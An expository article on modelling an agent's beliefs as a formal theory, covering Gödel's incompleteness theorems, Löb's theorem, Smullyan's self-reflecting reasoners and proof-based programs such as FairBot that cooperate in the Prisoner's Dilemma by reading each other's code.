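# Modelling an agent's beliefs as a set of logical sentences

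## Sentences, theories and the limits of proof

Decision theorists and logicians often represent an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences in a formal language. The agent may be a person, an idealised reasoner or a program, and it counts as believing a claim when the set contains the sentence that expresses it. Many authors also assume that the set contains everything that follows from its members and that a program could generate it from a list of axioms. Logicians call a set with both properties a formal theory. Whether an agent's full set of beliefs is a formal theory matters because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that some truths cannot be proved in a consistent formal theory with enough arithmetic, including truths about the theory itself.

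### A set, its closure and a program

An agent might have just two beliefs, p and "if p then q", where p is the sentence "it rained last night" and q is "the road is wet". The set of its beliefs then does not contain q.

The closure of that set is the smallest set that includes the two sentences and contains every logical consequence of what it contains. So it contains q, "p and q", "p or r" for any sentence r, and every truth of logic. The closure is infinite, so nobody could write it out in full, but a short program can print its members one at a time. The program runs through all finite sequences of sentences, checks whether each is a correct proof from the agent's two beliefs, and prints the last line of every sequence that passes.

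A theorist could use any of these to model the agent's beliefs. Choosing the closure assumes logical omniscience, the idealisation that an agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. On the two-sentence model, an agent that has never put its two beliefs together does not believe that the road is wet. The program suits an agent that reasons over time, because it eventually prints q but has printed only finitely many sentences at any given moment.

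A set of sentences can have closure without being printable by a program, and vice versa. A program that prints only p and "if p then q" has an output without closure, because it omits q. The set of all true sentences of arithmetic contains all its own consequences, but Gödel's first theorem implies that no program prints exactly that set.

### Sentences, proofs and theories

A formal language consists of a fixed stock of symbols and exact rules for combining them. *Formal Background for the Incompleteness and Undefinability Theorems* (Heck 2022) sets out the language of arithmetic, which has symbols for zero, "plus one" (written S), addition, multiplication and "less than", along with the usual logical vocabulary of "not", "or", "every" and "some". A sentence is a well-formed formula with no free variables, meaning that each variable is bound by an "every" or a "some". "Every x is even"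 is a sentence, but "x is even" is not, because its x is free. An interpretation fixes what the symbols stand for and so makes each sentence true or false. "Every x is even" is false on the standard interpretation, where the variables range over the natural numbers.

A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or comes from earlier formulas by a fixed rule. The best-known rule is modus ponens, which derives B from A and "if A then B". A machine can check a proof line by line without interpreting the symbols. Saying that a sentence follows from others can mean either that it can be proved from them or that it is true in every interpretation that makes them true. In ordinary first-order logic the two meanings are equivalent, by a theorem that Gödel proved in 1929.

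Usage of the word "theory" varies. Heck applies it to any set of formulas and calls the members axioms. The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* reserves it for sets that contain all their logical consequences, and calls a theory axiomatizable if all its members follow from axioms that a program can recognise. Here, a formal theory, or theory for short, contains all its logical consequences and has axioms that a program can list. (Requiring axioms that a program can recognise would give the same theories. If we replace the nth axiom on a list with a conjunction of n copies of itself, a program can recognise the new axioms by generating a bounded number of entries from the old list.) "T proves A" means that there is a proof of A from the axioms of T.

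Every theory in this sense is computably enumerable, which means that some program prints all its members, one after another, and nothing else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* uses the older term "recursively enumerable" and contrasts it with "decidable", which describes a set when a program can tell, for any candidate, whether it belongs. Once the first program prints a sentence, we know that the sentence belongs to the theory. If a sentence hasn't appeared yet, we may not know whether it ever will. We could settle every case only if a second program printed everything that does not belong. We would then run both programs and wait for the sentence to appear in one output or the other.

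A theory is consistent if it does not contain both a sentence and its negation. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent theory contains every sentence of its language. A theory of arithmetic is therefore consistent exactly when it does not prove "0=1". A theory is sound if it proves only true sentences. Every sound theory is consistent, because a sentence and its negation are never both true.

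A consistent set of beliefs is not necessarily sound, because some of the beliefs may be false. If the night was dry, the agent with two beliefs is wrong about the rain and perhaps about the road, but its beliefs are still consistent. Further deduction will not expose the mistake, since it only derives consequences of what the agent already accepts. In arithmetic, a consistent theory can even prove a false statement about its own proofs.

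### How arithmetic describes programs and proofs

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. Seven of its axioms govern "plus one", addition and multiplication. PA also includes the principle of induction: if zero has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA has infinitely many axioms because it includes one instance of induction for every property that a formula can express, but a program can easily check whether a given sentence is an axiom.

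Nothing in this language refers to sentences, proofs or programs. Gödel's solution was to code such things as numbers. He assigned a number to each symbol, then used elementary number theory to pack any finite sequence of numbers into a single one. Every formula then has a code number, and so does every proof, since a proof is a sequence of formulas. The details of the scheme hardly matter, as long as a machine can convert expressions to numbers and back.

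A program can check whether one number codes a proof, from the axioms of T, of the sentence that another number codes. PA is strong enough to represent any relation that a program can check, which means there is an arithmetical formula that PA proves for each pair of numbers that stand in the relation and refutes for every other pair. Putting "there is a number y such that" in front of the formula for the proof relation gives a formula true of exactly the codes of sentences that T proves. Logicians abbreviate it with a box, so □A is the arithmetical sentence "there is a proof of A in T". The notation is slightly misleading, as *The Unprovability of Consistency* points out, because □A contains the numeral for A's code and not A itself.

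PA can also express claims about programs. Running a program for t steps settles whether it halts with a given output after exactly t steps, so PA has a formula for that relation, and the claim that a program eventually prints a given sentence can be written as a claim about numbers. PA proves every true claim of this kind, because the finite record of the run serves as a proof, but it may be unable to disprove a false one. An agent whose beliefs include PA can therefore have beliefs about programs, including any program that prints the agent's own beliefs.

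### The diagonal lemma

Coding also allows a sentence to be equivalent to a claim about its own code number. According to the diagonal lemma, for any formula F(x) with one free variable there is a sentence D such that PA proves

D ↔ F(⌜D⌝),

where ⌜D⌝ is the numeral for the code of D and ↔ means "if and only if". A sentence of this kind is a diagonal sentence. The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* rests on one mechanical operation, which is to take a formula with a free variable and put a numeral in the variable's place. Nothing prevents us from putting in the numeral for the formula's own code.

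Let B(x) be the formula "the result of putting the numeral for x into the formula with code x has property F". Let k be the code of B(x), and let D be the sentence we get by putting the numeral for k into B(x). D states that the result of putting the numeral for k into the formula with code k has property F. That formula is B(x), so the result is D itself. PA can carry out this calculation, since it is a particular operation on particular numbers, and so PA proves that D holds if and only if the code of D has property F.

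The lemma makes D and F(⌜D⌝) provably equivalent, which guarantees that they are true or false together but not that they have the same meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore advises caution about saying that D refers to itself. The theorems below require only the equivalence.

### Gödel's two theorems

For any theory T that contains PA, applying the lemma to "x is not provable in T" gives a sentence G such that T proves G ↔ ¬□G (¬ means "not").

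Suppose T proved G. Since T can verify any actual proof, it would also prove □G. But from G and the equivalence, T would prove ¬□G. So if T is consistent, it does not prove G. G is then true, because it is equivalent to the absence of a proof of G. If T is sound, it does not prove ¬G either, since ¬G is false. Gödel's own argument that T does not prove ¬G needed an assumption somewhat weaker than soundness but stronger than consistency. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a slightly different sentence for which consistency is enough. With Rosser's improvement, the first incompleteness theorem says that if a consistent theory contains a certain modest amount of arithmetic, there is a sentence in its language that it neither proves nor refutes.

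The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that provability is always relative to a theory, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to say that Gödel found truths nobody could ever prove. Adding G to the axioms of T gives a larger theory that proves G in one line, although this theory has an unprovable sentence of its own. Gödel's theorem also implies that no program can print exactly the truths of arithmetic. The set of those truths is consistent and settles every question of arithmetic, so if a program could list it, it would be a theory of the kind the theorem rules out. An agent that believed all and only the truths of arithmetic would therefore have beliefs that were closed under logical consequence but were not a formal theory.

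Some theories are too weak for the theorem to apply. The closure of our agent's two beliefs about rain and roads contains essentially no arithmetic. The theory of addition without multiplication proves or disproves every sentence in its language, and so does first-order Euclidean geometry.

A theory of arithmetic T is consistent exactly when it does not prove "0=1", so the arithmetical sentence ¬□(0=1) expresses the consistency of T. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if T is consistent and contains PA, T does not prove this sentence. Such a proof would not have reassured anyone who doubted T, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. According to *The Unprovability of Consistency*, the theorem matters more because it rules out what David Hilbert had hoped to do, which was to establish the consistency of powerful mathematical theories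 within a much weaker one. If a powerful theory cannot prove its own consistency, no weaker part of it can prove that it is consistent either.

The second theorem also shows that a consistent theory can prove a false statement about proofs. Add to PA the axiom "PA proves 0=1", and call the result PA⁺. If PA is consistent, the new axiom is false, but PA⁺ is still consistent. A contradiction in PA⁺ would give a proof in PA that the axiom is false, and so a proof in PA of PA's own consistency, which the second theorem rules out. For each particular number, PA⁺ proves that it does not code a proof of "0=1" in PA, yet PA⁺ also proves that some number does. PA⁺ also proves its own inconsistency, since whatever PA proves, PA⁺ proves as well. An agent with these beliefs would wrongly believe that they led to a contradiction.

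### Löb's theorem

Gödel's sentence G is equivalent to the statement that G is unprovable. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that expresses its own provability is provable. Unlike G, such a sentence leads to no obvious contradiction whether we assume it is provable or unprovable, so the answer is hard to guess.

Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on how one expresses "provable". Halbach and Visser (2014), in *The Henkin Sentence*, reconstruct a simple version of his point, which Henkin suggested. We replace the ordinary formula for "provable" with "x is provable and x is not s", where s is a particular sentence. With a suitable diagonal construction, we can choose s to be the sentence that applies the new formula to s. Then s is refutable, because it implies that s is not s. Since a consistent theory does not prove s, the new formula is still true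 of exactly the provable sentences, and through it s expresses its own provability. Henkin objected that the formula does not really express provability, although it is true of the right sentences.

Two years later the question received its accepted answer. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, listed conditions that the standard formula meets and derived a general theorem from them. He gave five conditions, of which, as Halbach and Visser note, the argument needs only three. For all sentences A and B:

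- **P1.** If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- **P2.** T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B), where the arrow means "if … then".
- **P3.** T proves □A → □□A.

P1 holds because any actual proof of A has a code number, and PA can prove by calculation that this number codes a proof of A. P2 holds because a proof of "if A then B", followed by a proof of A, becomes a proof of B with one more line, and PA can prove that proofs can be joined in this way. P3 is P1 stated inside the theory, and its full proof takes about a dozen tedious pages. Kreisel's doctored formula violates P2. Some formulas that do not express provability, such as "x is the code of a sentence", also satisfy all three conditions. This does not affect the theorem, which requires only that the standard formula satisfy them.

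Löb's theorem states that if T contains PA, and T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

The proof follows the pattern of a paradox in ordinary language, which Löb included at the suggestion of his referee, Henkin. Let A be any sentence, and consider "If this sentence is true, then so is A." Suppose the quoted sentence is true. Then what it states holds, so A is true. This shows that if the quoted sentence is true, so is A, which is just what the quoted sentence states. The quoted sentence is therefore true, and so is A. The same reasoning would establish any sentence. It can't be carried out in arithmetic, because arithmetic has no formula for "true". If we use "provable" instead, the argument is missing only the step from "A is provable" to A, which the hypothesis of Löb's theorem supplies.

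We assume that T proves □A → A. Applying the diagonal lemma to the formula "if x is provable, then A" gives a sentence S. T proves each of the following lines.

1. S ↔ (□S → A). This is what the diagonal lemma provides: S is equivalent to "if S is provable, then A".
2. S → (□S → A). One direction of line 1.
3. □(S → (□S → A)). T has proved line 2, so by P1 it proves that line 2 is provable.
4. □S → □(□S → A). By P2, if S is provable, so is "if S is provable, then A".
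5. □S → (□□S → □A). P2 again, applied inside line 4.
6. □S → □□S. This is P3: if S is provable, it is provable that S is provable.
7. □S → □A. From lines 5 and 6: if S is provable, so is A.
8. □A → A. The assumption.
9. □S → A. From lines 7 and 8: if S is provable, then A.
10. S. Line 9 is the right-hand side of the equivalence in line 1.
11. □S. T has proved S, so by P1 it proves that S is provable.
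12. A. From lines 9 and 11, by modus ponens.

The assumption about A enters only at line 8. Everything above that line holds for any sentence A, true or false.

Löb's theorem answers Henkin's question: if T proves H ↔ □H, then it proves □H → H, and so it proves H. The theorem also applies to sentences that are not about their own provability, such as an unsettled conjecture. PA proves "If PA proves the conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if it proves the conjecture itself, in which case the implication follows trivially. This is surprising because the implication seems to claim only that PA is reliable about the conjecture. An agent whose beliefs form a consistent theory containing PA therefore cannot accept, for every sentence, that if it proves the sentence then the sentence is true, and in that sense it lacks self-trust.

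The second incompleteness theorem follows when we take A to be "0=1". Suppose that T proves its own consistency, ¬□(0=1). A theory that proves the negation of a sentence also proves every conditional that starts from that sentence, so T proves □(0=1) → 0=1. By Löb's theorem, T then proves "0=1" and is inconsistent. Hence no consistent theory that contains PA proves its own consistency. Gödel had already argued from this theorem towards Löb's in 1933, when he observed that a system containing arithmetic that proved □A → A for every A would prove its own consistency, which the incompleteness theorem forbids.

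The derivation relies on P1 to P3, and it can fail under an unusual definition of "provable". Rosser's definition counts a sentence as provable if it has a proof and no proof of its negation has a smaller code. For a consistent theory, this picks out the same sentences as the standard definition. But PA does prove that "0=1" is not provable in Rosser's sense, because there is a proof that 0 is not 1, and PA can prove that none of the finitely many smaller numbers codes a proof of "0=1". So what an agent can prove about its own beliefs depends on how it describes them, even when two descriptions fit the same set.

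The literature takes four positions on whether an agent's beliefs form a theory, and so fall under these results. The first models the agent as a formal theory and accepts the theorems as facts about the agent. The second takes belief to consist of stored sentences, which need not include everything that follows from them. Third, many decision theorists infer beliefs from an agent's choices and treat what the agent believes as propositions, often modelled as sets of possible states, so the wording of a sentence does not matter. The fourth keeps sentences but treats belief as a matter of degree, with the agent assigning each sentence a probability between 0 and 1.

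## The case for treating an agent as a formal theory

According to the first position, an agent believes exactly what its axioms prove. Any theorem about what those axioms can prove is then also a theorem about what the agent believes, and can be used to predict the agent's actions if it acts on its beliefs. The logician Raymond Smullyan developed this comparison between belief and proof in the 1980s for people who reason about their own beliefs. Decision theorists later applied it to programs that choose actions by proving statements about themselves and one another.

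### Smullyan's reasoners

In *Logicians who reason about themselves*, Smullyan (1986) replaced the formal theory with a person who reasons. Instead of writing that a theory T proves A, he writes that the reasoner sooner or later believes A, abbreviated BA. The reasoner's habits of thought replace the theory's axioms and rules.

A puzzle in his book *Forever Undecided* (1987) illustrates why those habits need exact definitions. On an island, every native is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. A native tells a visitor, "You will never know that I'm a knight." The remark seems to produce a paradox, but only if the visitor thinks it through instead of walking away.

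Smullyan's simplest reasoner, type 1, eventually believes every tautology, meaning every sentence true by its propositional form alone, such as "p or not p". If she ever believes both p and "if p then q", she comes to believe q. The set of everything she ever believes is therefore closed under propositional logic, although at any given moment she may not yet believe some of it. She need not have any beliefs about her own beliefs.

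A reasoner of type 4 does. She is of type 1 and also meets three conditions, for all p and q:

- If she believes p, she believes that she believes p.
- She believes that if she believes p and "if p then q", she will believe q.
- She believes that if she believes p, she will believe that she believes p.

These are the conditions P1 to P3 from which Löb derived his theorem, with "she believes" in place of the box. Beyond these, his proof needs only a diagonal sentence. Smullyan calls a reasoner reflexive if for every q there is some p such that she believes "p is true if and only if my believing p implies q". A reflexive reasoner of type 4 obeys Löb's theorem: if she believes "if I ever believe q, then q is true", she will believe q. Suppose such a reasoner is ill and believes that her treatment will work if she believes it will. She will then believe that it will work.

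A native's remark can play the role of a diagonal sentence without any coding. Suppose a native tells the reasoner, "You will never believe that I am a knight", and let k be the sentence that he is a knight. He is a knight exactly when his remark is true, so k is equivalent to ¬Bk, which has the same form as Gödel's sentence G. Suppose also that the reasoner is consistent, is of type 4 and knows the rules of the island. If she believed k, she would believe Bk, and by the equivalence she would also believe ¬Bk, so she would be inconsistent. To rule out her believing ¬k, we must also assume that she is stable. *Forever Undecided* calls a reasoner stable if she believes p whenever she believes that she believes p. If a stable reasoner believed ¬k, she would believe Bk by the equivalence, then k by stability, and would again be inconsistent. She will therefore never decide whether he is a knight.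 Since she never believes that he is one, his remark was true and he is a knight.

This is Gödel's first incompleteness theorem applied to a person's beliefs, with stability replacing the assumption that a theory is sound. The argument relies on a few conditions on what the reasoner believes, regardless of how she comes to believe it, so it applies to anything that meets those conditions.

### Why decision theorists wanted the model

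In a textbook decision problem, the agent chooses from a list of options, and the rest of the world responds in a fixed way. An agent that is part of its world may face a harder problem, because its payoff may depend on what other programs do after inspecting its program. In the 1980s, Ken Binmore proposed that game theorists model players as Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a program) that exchange their code numbers before they play.

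*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) points out that if two programs each begin by running the other to predict what it will do, neither finishes. A proof can avoid this because it can establish what a program outputs without executing it step by step. For example, we might prove that a program always returns an even number just by noticing that its last instruction doubles an integer.

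The proofs need a language that can describe any program, such as the language of arithmetic. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) give this as their reason for using Peano arithmetic or an extension of it in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. Earlier researchers had invented special programming languages for their players, whereas proofs in arithmetic apply to programs in any language, including two programs in different languages. An agent can also refer to itself in these proofs, because the technique behind the diagonal lemma lets a program contain a description of its own code. When the agent reasons about "what I will do", it is reasoning about the output of a particular program.

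### An agent that acts on proofs

A proof-based decision agent has the simplest design that uses these resources. Let A be the agent's program, which outputs an action. Let U be a program that represents the world and outputs the agent's payoff. U may run A along the way, just as the real world contains the agent. A works as follows:

1. It goes through every proof in PA up to some fixed length.
2. It records each proof whose last line has the form "if A outputs a, then U outputs u".
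3. It outputs the action that comes with the highest payoff u on record, or a default action if the record is empty.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a good test. Each of two players either cooperates (C) or defects (D), without knowing what the other will choose. The table uses the payoffs from *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016), with the first player's payoff first.

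| | Second player: C | Second player: D |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First player: D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns one unit more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Most game theorists therefore expect two rational players to defect and receive 1 each, although both would prefer to receive 2.

Suppose that both players are copies of A. Then U runs A for the first player, runs A again for the second, and looks up the first player's payoff. PA has a short proof of "if A outputs C, then U outputs 2", because the same program with the same input gives the same output twice, so if one copy cooperates, both do. This proof does not depend on what A actually does. If A's search is long enough to find it, A will choose an action that it has proved yields at least 2. PA is sound, so A will receive the proven payoff. Two copies that act alike can receive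 at least 2 only by cooperating, so A cooperates.

The conclusion is an old one. Barasz and colleagues trace it to Anatol Rapoport, who argued in the 1960s that two fully rational players in identical positions will choose alike and should therefore both cooperate. Critics could reply that nothing guarantees that the players will choose alike. For two copies of A, the guarantee is a theorem. (Designs of this kind have a known weakness, which is that a conditional about an action the agent will not take is true whatever payoff it promises, so spurious proofs can mislead the agent.)

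### Programs that read each other's code

Most opponents an agent faces are not copies of it. In a program game, each player submits a program, each program receives the other's code, and then each outputs an action. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004 for a pair of programs where neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

Two programs that always defect form an equilibrium. Tennenholtz and others before him also found a cooperative one, in which both players submit CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots earn 2 each, and a player who submits anything else against CliqueBot earns at most 1. But any difference in the code, even an added comment that doesn't affect what the program does, makes both programs defect.

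FairBot, the main example in Barasz and colleagues, cooperates with a program X if PA proves "X cooperates with FairBot", and otherwise defects, regardless of how X's code is written. So it cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates. It defects against DefectBot, which always defects, because PA is sound and therefore does not prove the false statement that DefectBot cooperates.

It is much less clear what two FairBots do against each other. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. This requirement looks circular, so it seems that both must defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists a version of this question. All of them either expected defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation, such as that cooperating would be better for both programs.

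In fact the two FairBots cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. Let F be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

1. By its definition, FairBot cooperates with FairBot exactly when PA proves F. PA can verify this from the code, so PA proves F ↔ □F.
2. In particular, PA proves □F → F.
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves F.
4. The proof that FairBot looks for therefore exists, and FairBot cooperates.

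Line 1 makes F provably equivalent to its own provability, so F is one of the sentences Henkin asked about, and it is provable for the reason Löb gave. The argument for defection assumed that a proof of F would have to start from the fact that one program had already found a proof. Löb's proof starts from a diagonal sentence instead and does not require simulating either program.

The same method works for two FairBots with different code, which CliqueBot could not handle. Let A now be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". PA proves each of these lines:

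1. □B → A, and □A → B. Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof of both sentences yields a proof of each.
3. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from lines 1 and 2.
4. A and B. This is Löb's theorem, applied to line 3.

No opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates, because FairBot cooperates only when PA proves that the opponent does too, and what PA proves is true. Two FairBots therefore form a program equilibrium. If one player submits a different program and FairBot cooperates with it, that program must be cooperating as well, so the player still gets 2. If FairBot defects, the player gets at most 1.

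The argument needs PA to be sound, not just consistent. Suppose a FairBot relied on PA⁺, the consistent theory with the false axiom "PA proves 0=1", and met an opponent that cooperates if and only if PA proves 0=1. The opponent defects, but PA⁺ proves that it cooperates, so this FairBot would cooperate and receive 0. As Barasz and colleagues observe, this FairBot would still cooperate with one that relied on a true extension of PA. Löb's argument requires only that the two programs share a core of arithmetic, so their theories can contradict each other outside that core.

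Gödel's second theorem also limits what an agent's own theory can prove about the agent's behaviour. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only if its theory, PA, proves that DefectBot cooperates. PA disproves that sentence, so it could also prove the sentence only if PA were inconsistent. "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is therefore equivalent, within PA, to the consistency of PA, which PA cannot prove. An outsider who accepts that PA is consistent can still predict that FairBot will defect.

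This limit affects the design of better programs. Barasz and colleagues consider it a defect of FairBot that it cooperates with CooperateBot, since defecting would earn 3 instead of 2. They compare this to a person with a cold, who does not feel obliged to spread the virus in return for its not having mutated into something worse. Their PrudentBot cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot and a stronger theory, PA+1, proves that X defects against DefectBot. PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against CooperateBot because CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot. If PrudentBot ran both tests in PA, it would defect against FairBot, since PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. No program can do best against every opponent, however, because for any program there is an opponent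 that defects against it and cooperates with every other program.

Critch answers an objection suggested by causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it would cause. Imagine two FairBots on computers in separate rooms. By the time the second prints its answer, the first has already settled on cooperation and can no longer be affected, so the objection is that the second should print D and collect 3. Critch replies that this outcome is not available to anyone who plays against FairBot. The second program's choice is fixed by its code, which the first program has read. A program that would print D at that point has different code from FairBot, and no proof exists that it cooperates, so the first program would have defected.

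### Agents with a limit on proof length

Löb's theorem places no limit on the length of a proof. The agents in Barasz and colleagues are, strictly speaking, formulas of arithmetic. A program that searched through infinitely many proofs would never finish if no proof of the opponent's cooperation existed, so it would never defect. A FairBot that can run must therefore limit its search. FairBot(k) examines every proof of at most k characters and defects if none shows that the opponent cooperates.

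FairBot(k)'s behaviour depends on k, the limit on the length of proofs it can find. Critch and colleagues note that ten characters are too few to write down even a proof that DefectBot defects, while a billion should be plenty. With a very small k, FairBot(k) defects against everything, including itself. For large k, the proof that two copies cooperate might always be slightly too long for them to find.

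Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem rules this out. Write □ₙA for "A has a proof of at most n characters". Let p(k) be a formula about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. If the theory proves that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k, then there is a threshold beyond which it proves p(k) for every k. How fast f must grow depends on how long a proof the theory needs to verify that another proof exists. If that length is proportional to the length of the original proof, which Critch thinks reasonable for practical theorem provers, f only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k.

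The logarithm appears because one proof of fixed length can cover every k. Applying that proof to a particular k adds a line containing the numeral for k, and the length of a binary numeral grows only with the logarithm of the number. When k is a trillion, the numeral has 40 digits, while the program can examine proofs of up to a trillion characters. The search limit grows much faster than the proof the program needs, so for large enough k the proof is within the limit.

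Critch's derivation follows Löb's, but limits the length of the proof that each box refers to. The diagonal sentence becomes a formula ψ(k), which is provably equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)". The function g grows faster than the logarithm of k but more slowly than f. Each of Löb's steps makes the proofs somewhat longer, and the condition on f keeps the total length below f(k) once k is large.

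For two copies of FairBot(k), let p(k) be "FairBot(k) cooperates with FairBot(k)" and let f(k) be k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, FairBot(k) finds it and cooperates, so p(k) is true. PA can verify this implication for all k from the code. Hence two copies cooperate whenever k is large enough. Critch extends the result to pairs of programs with different code and limits. Each program must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other cooperates, and must allow for longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer.

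Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists how large k has to be as an open problem and asks for an explicit threshold in some specific proof system. An exhaustive search would be infeasible at lengths far below a billion characters, since even an alphabet of two symbols gives about 10³⁰ strings of length 100. Critch and colleagues assume exhaustive search for simplicity and expect their results to hold for provers that search more cleverly.

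The theorem also gives unwanted results. Critch and colleagues call FairBot(k) DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and pair it with a mirror image, CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will defect. For large k, two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems more generous than DUPOC. If there is a short enough proof that CUPOD defects against itself, CUPOD finds it and defects, so the statement that CUPOD defects against itself also satisfies the hypothesis of the bounded theorem.

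### Machine-checked results

Critch derived his theorem from assumptions about the efficiency of an unspecified proof system. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, removed the assumptions for one concrete system, PA with two added constants that name the actions. They verified the results in Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. The hardest part was showing that the system can confirm its own short proofs without the confirmations becoming too long, which took 96,000 of the 159,000 lines of code. In their result, the length of a confirmation grows with the 16th power of the length of the original proof, much faster than the proportional growth Critch had hoped for. This is still slow enough, because the argument only has to confirm proofs that are very short compared with k. Language models wrote most of the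 code, and Lean verified every step. Lean can't check whether the definitions capture what the theorists meant, so readers still have to judge ten of them.

Duclaux and colleagues also settled the open problem of what happens when FairBot(k) meets CUPOD(k). Their system treats the two actions symmetrically, because an axiom states that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, but not which is which. Swapping C and D throughout a proof therefore gives another proof of the same length. The same swap turns FairBot into CUPOD, so the two programs must take opposite actions when they meet. FairBot cannot be the one that cooperates, since nothing exploits it, so FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates for every k. The proof depends on the symmetry of this particular system.

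They also found an error in the earlier literature. Critch and colleagues had described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and had stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot. If the limit on proof length is large enough, the program actually defects against everything. Let p be "I defect" and q be "my opponent defects". The sentence that the program tries to prove is equivalent to "p or q", which follows from p alone. So if p has a short enough proof, the program finds a proof of "p or q" and defects, which makes p true. The bounded theorem then implies that p is provable, whatever the opponent does. Specialists misjudged a program of a few lines, which is some evidence for the formal approach, since informal reasoning about such programs is unreliable.

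Duclaux and colleagues determined the outcomes of 69 of the 78 pairings of twelve programs. The other nine depend on whether the system can prove, in about n characters, that it contains no contradiction of length n or less, which is an unsolved problem in logic. When a program defects because its search failed, an opponent may need to prove that the search failed, and that proof can be longer than the search limit.

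The difficulty extends to PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues expected all their theorems to hold for agents with limited searches, given the right parameters. Duclaux and colleagues study a version of PrudentBot that has the same limit k for both of its tests, and whether two copies of it cooperate depends on unsolved questions of this kind. With no limit on proof length, PrudentBot could use a stronger theory to prove that a search fails. A limited program could only search further, and nobody knows how much further would be enough.

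### A precise idealisation

None of these authors claims that people or existing machines hold their beliefs as theorems of PA. Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results mean that sufficiently intelligent agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and answer "no, not yet", because their model assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of code and the computations may be too long to carry out. They add that the way humans read one another's minds bears only the slightest resemblance to the model. They claim to have shown that such cooperation is possible, but leave open whether it is practical.

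The case for the model is therefore that certain results hold for any agent whose beliefs meet certain conditions, whatever the agent is made of. Game theorists already reason this way when they assume perfectly rational players, but they seldom specify what such a player can work out about a copy of itself. The formal theory specifies this exactly, so it also shows where a real agent departs from the ideal. Someone who believes p and "if p then q" but never infers q is not of type 1, so Löb's theorem can't be used to predict her beliefs. A FairBot whose limit is below the threshold may defect against its own copy. A defender of the model can accept both examples, because each agent fails a condition that the theorem states.

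## Stored sentences without closure, and propositions read from choices

A student can learn the axioms of Peano arithmetic in an afternoon. If her beliefs form a theory, she then believes every theorem anyone will ever prove from them. In *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, Parikh (2007) calls this consequence absurd. If she already believed the theorems, she could not learn anything by proving them.

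In *Belief and Incompleteness*, the computer scientist Kurt Konolige imagines two artificial agents about to play chess. One asks whether the other knows the rules and learns that it does. The first agent infers that the second must also know whether White has a forced win, meaning a way of playing that wins whatever Black does. The second reflects and agrees that it must know, so they conclude that there is no reason to play. Chess is a finite game, so its rules do settle whether White has a forced win, but no foreseeable computer could search all the possible lines of play to find out. Both agents wrongly assumed that whoever knows some facts knows all their consequences, and the second made this mistake about itself.

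Some logicians keep closure but reinterpret the closed set. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), Isaac Levi takes it to contain what an agent is committed to believing. On this reading, the student is committed to every theorem of PA, and the chess players to the right answer about White, although none of them believes it yet. Jago's *Belief and Bounded Rationality* treats such commitments as an upper limit on what someone believes, and the judgements she has made as a lower limit.

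Commitments are useful for criticism, since we can show someone that she has rejected a consequence of her own judgements. They are little help in predicting her next move in chess, which depends on what she has managed to work out. To describe that, some authors identify her beliefs with sentences she has stored, and others read her beliefs from her choices.

### Sentences in memory

A programmer who wants a program to believe that snow is white writes an expression with that meaning and adds it to the program's collection of beliefs. Haas (1983), in *The Syntactic Theory of Belief and Knowledge*, proposed understanding belief in general this way, as sentences of a formal language stored in the agent's memory. He credited John McCarthy as the first artificial intelligence researcher to advocate the view.

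Haas was arguing against a theory he had adapted from Robert Moore's work on knowledge, in which an agent believes whatever is true in every situation its beliefs leave open. Suppose some students believe the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory. The axiom implies that every set has a well-ordering, which is an ordering where each non-empty subset has a first member. This consequence is true in every situation where the axiom is true, so the theory implies that the students believe it before anyone has shown them the proof. Haas thought the problem was that the theory describes beliefs but leaves out the reasoning that produces them. At any time an agent has drawn only finitely many inferences. A theory that leaves out inference can't distinguish easy inferences from hard ones, and in effect treats them all as taking no time.

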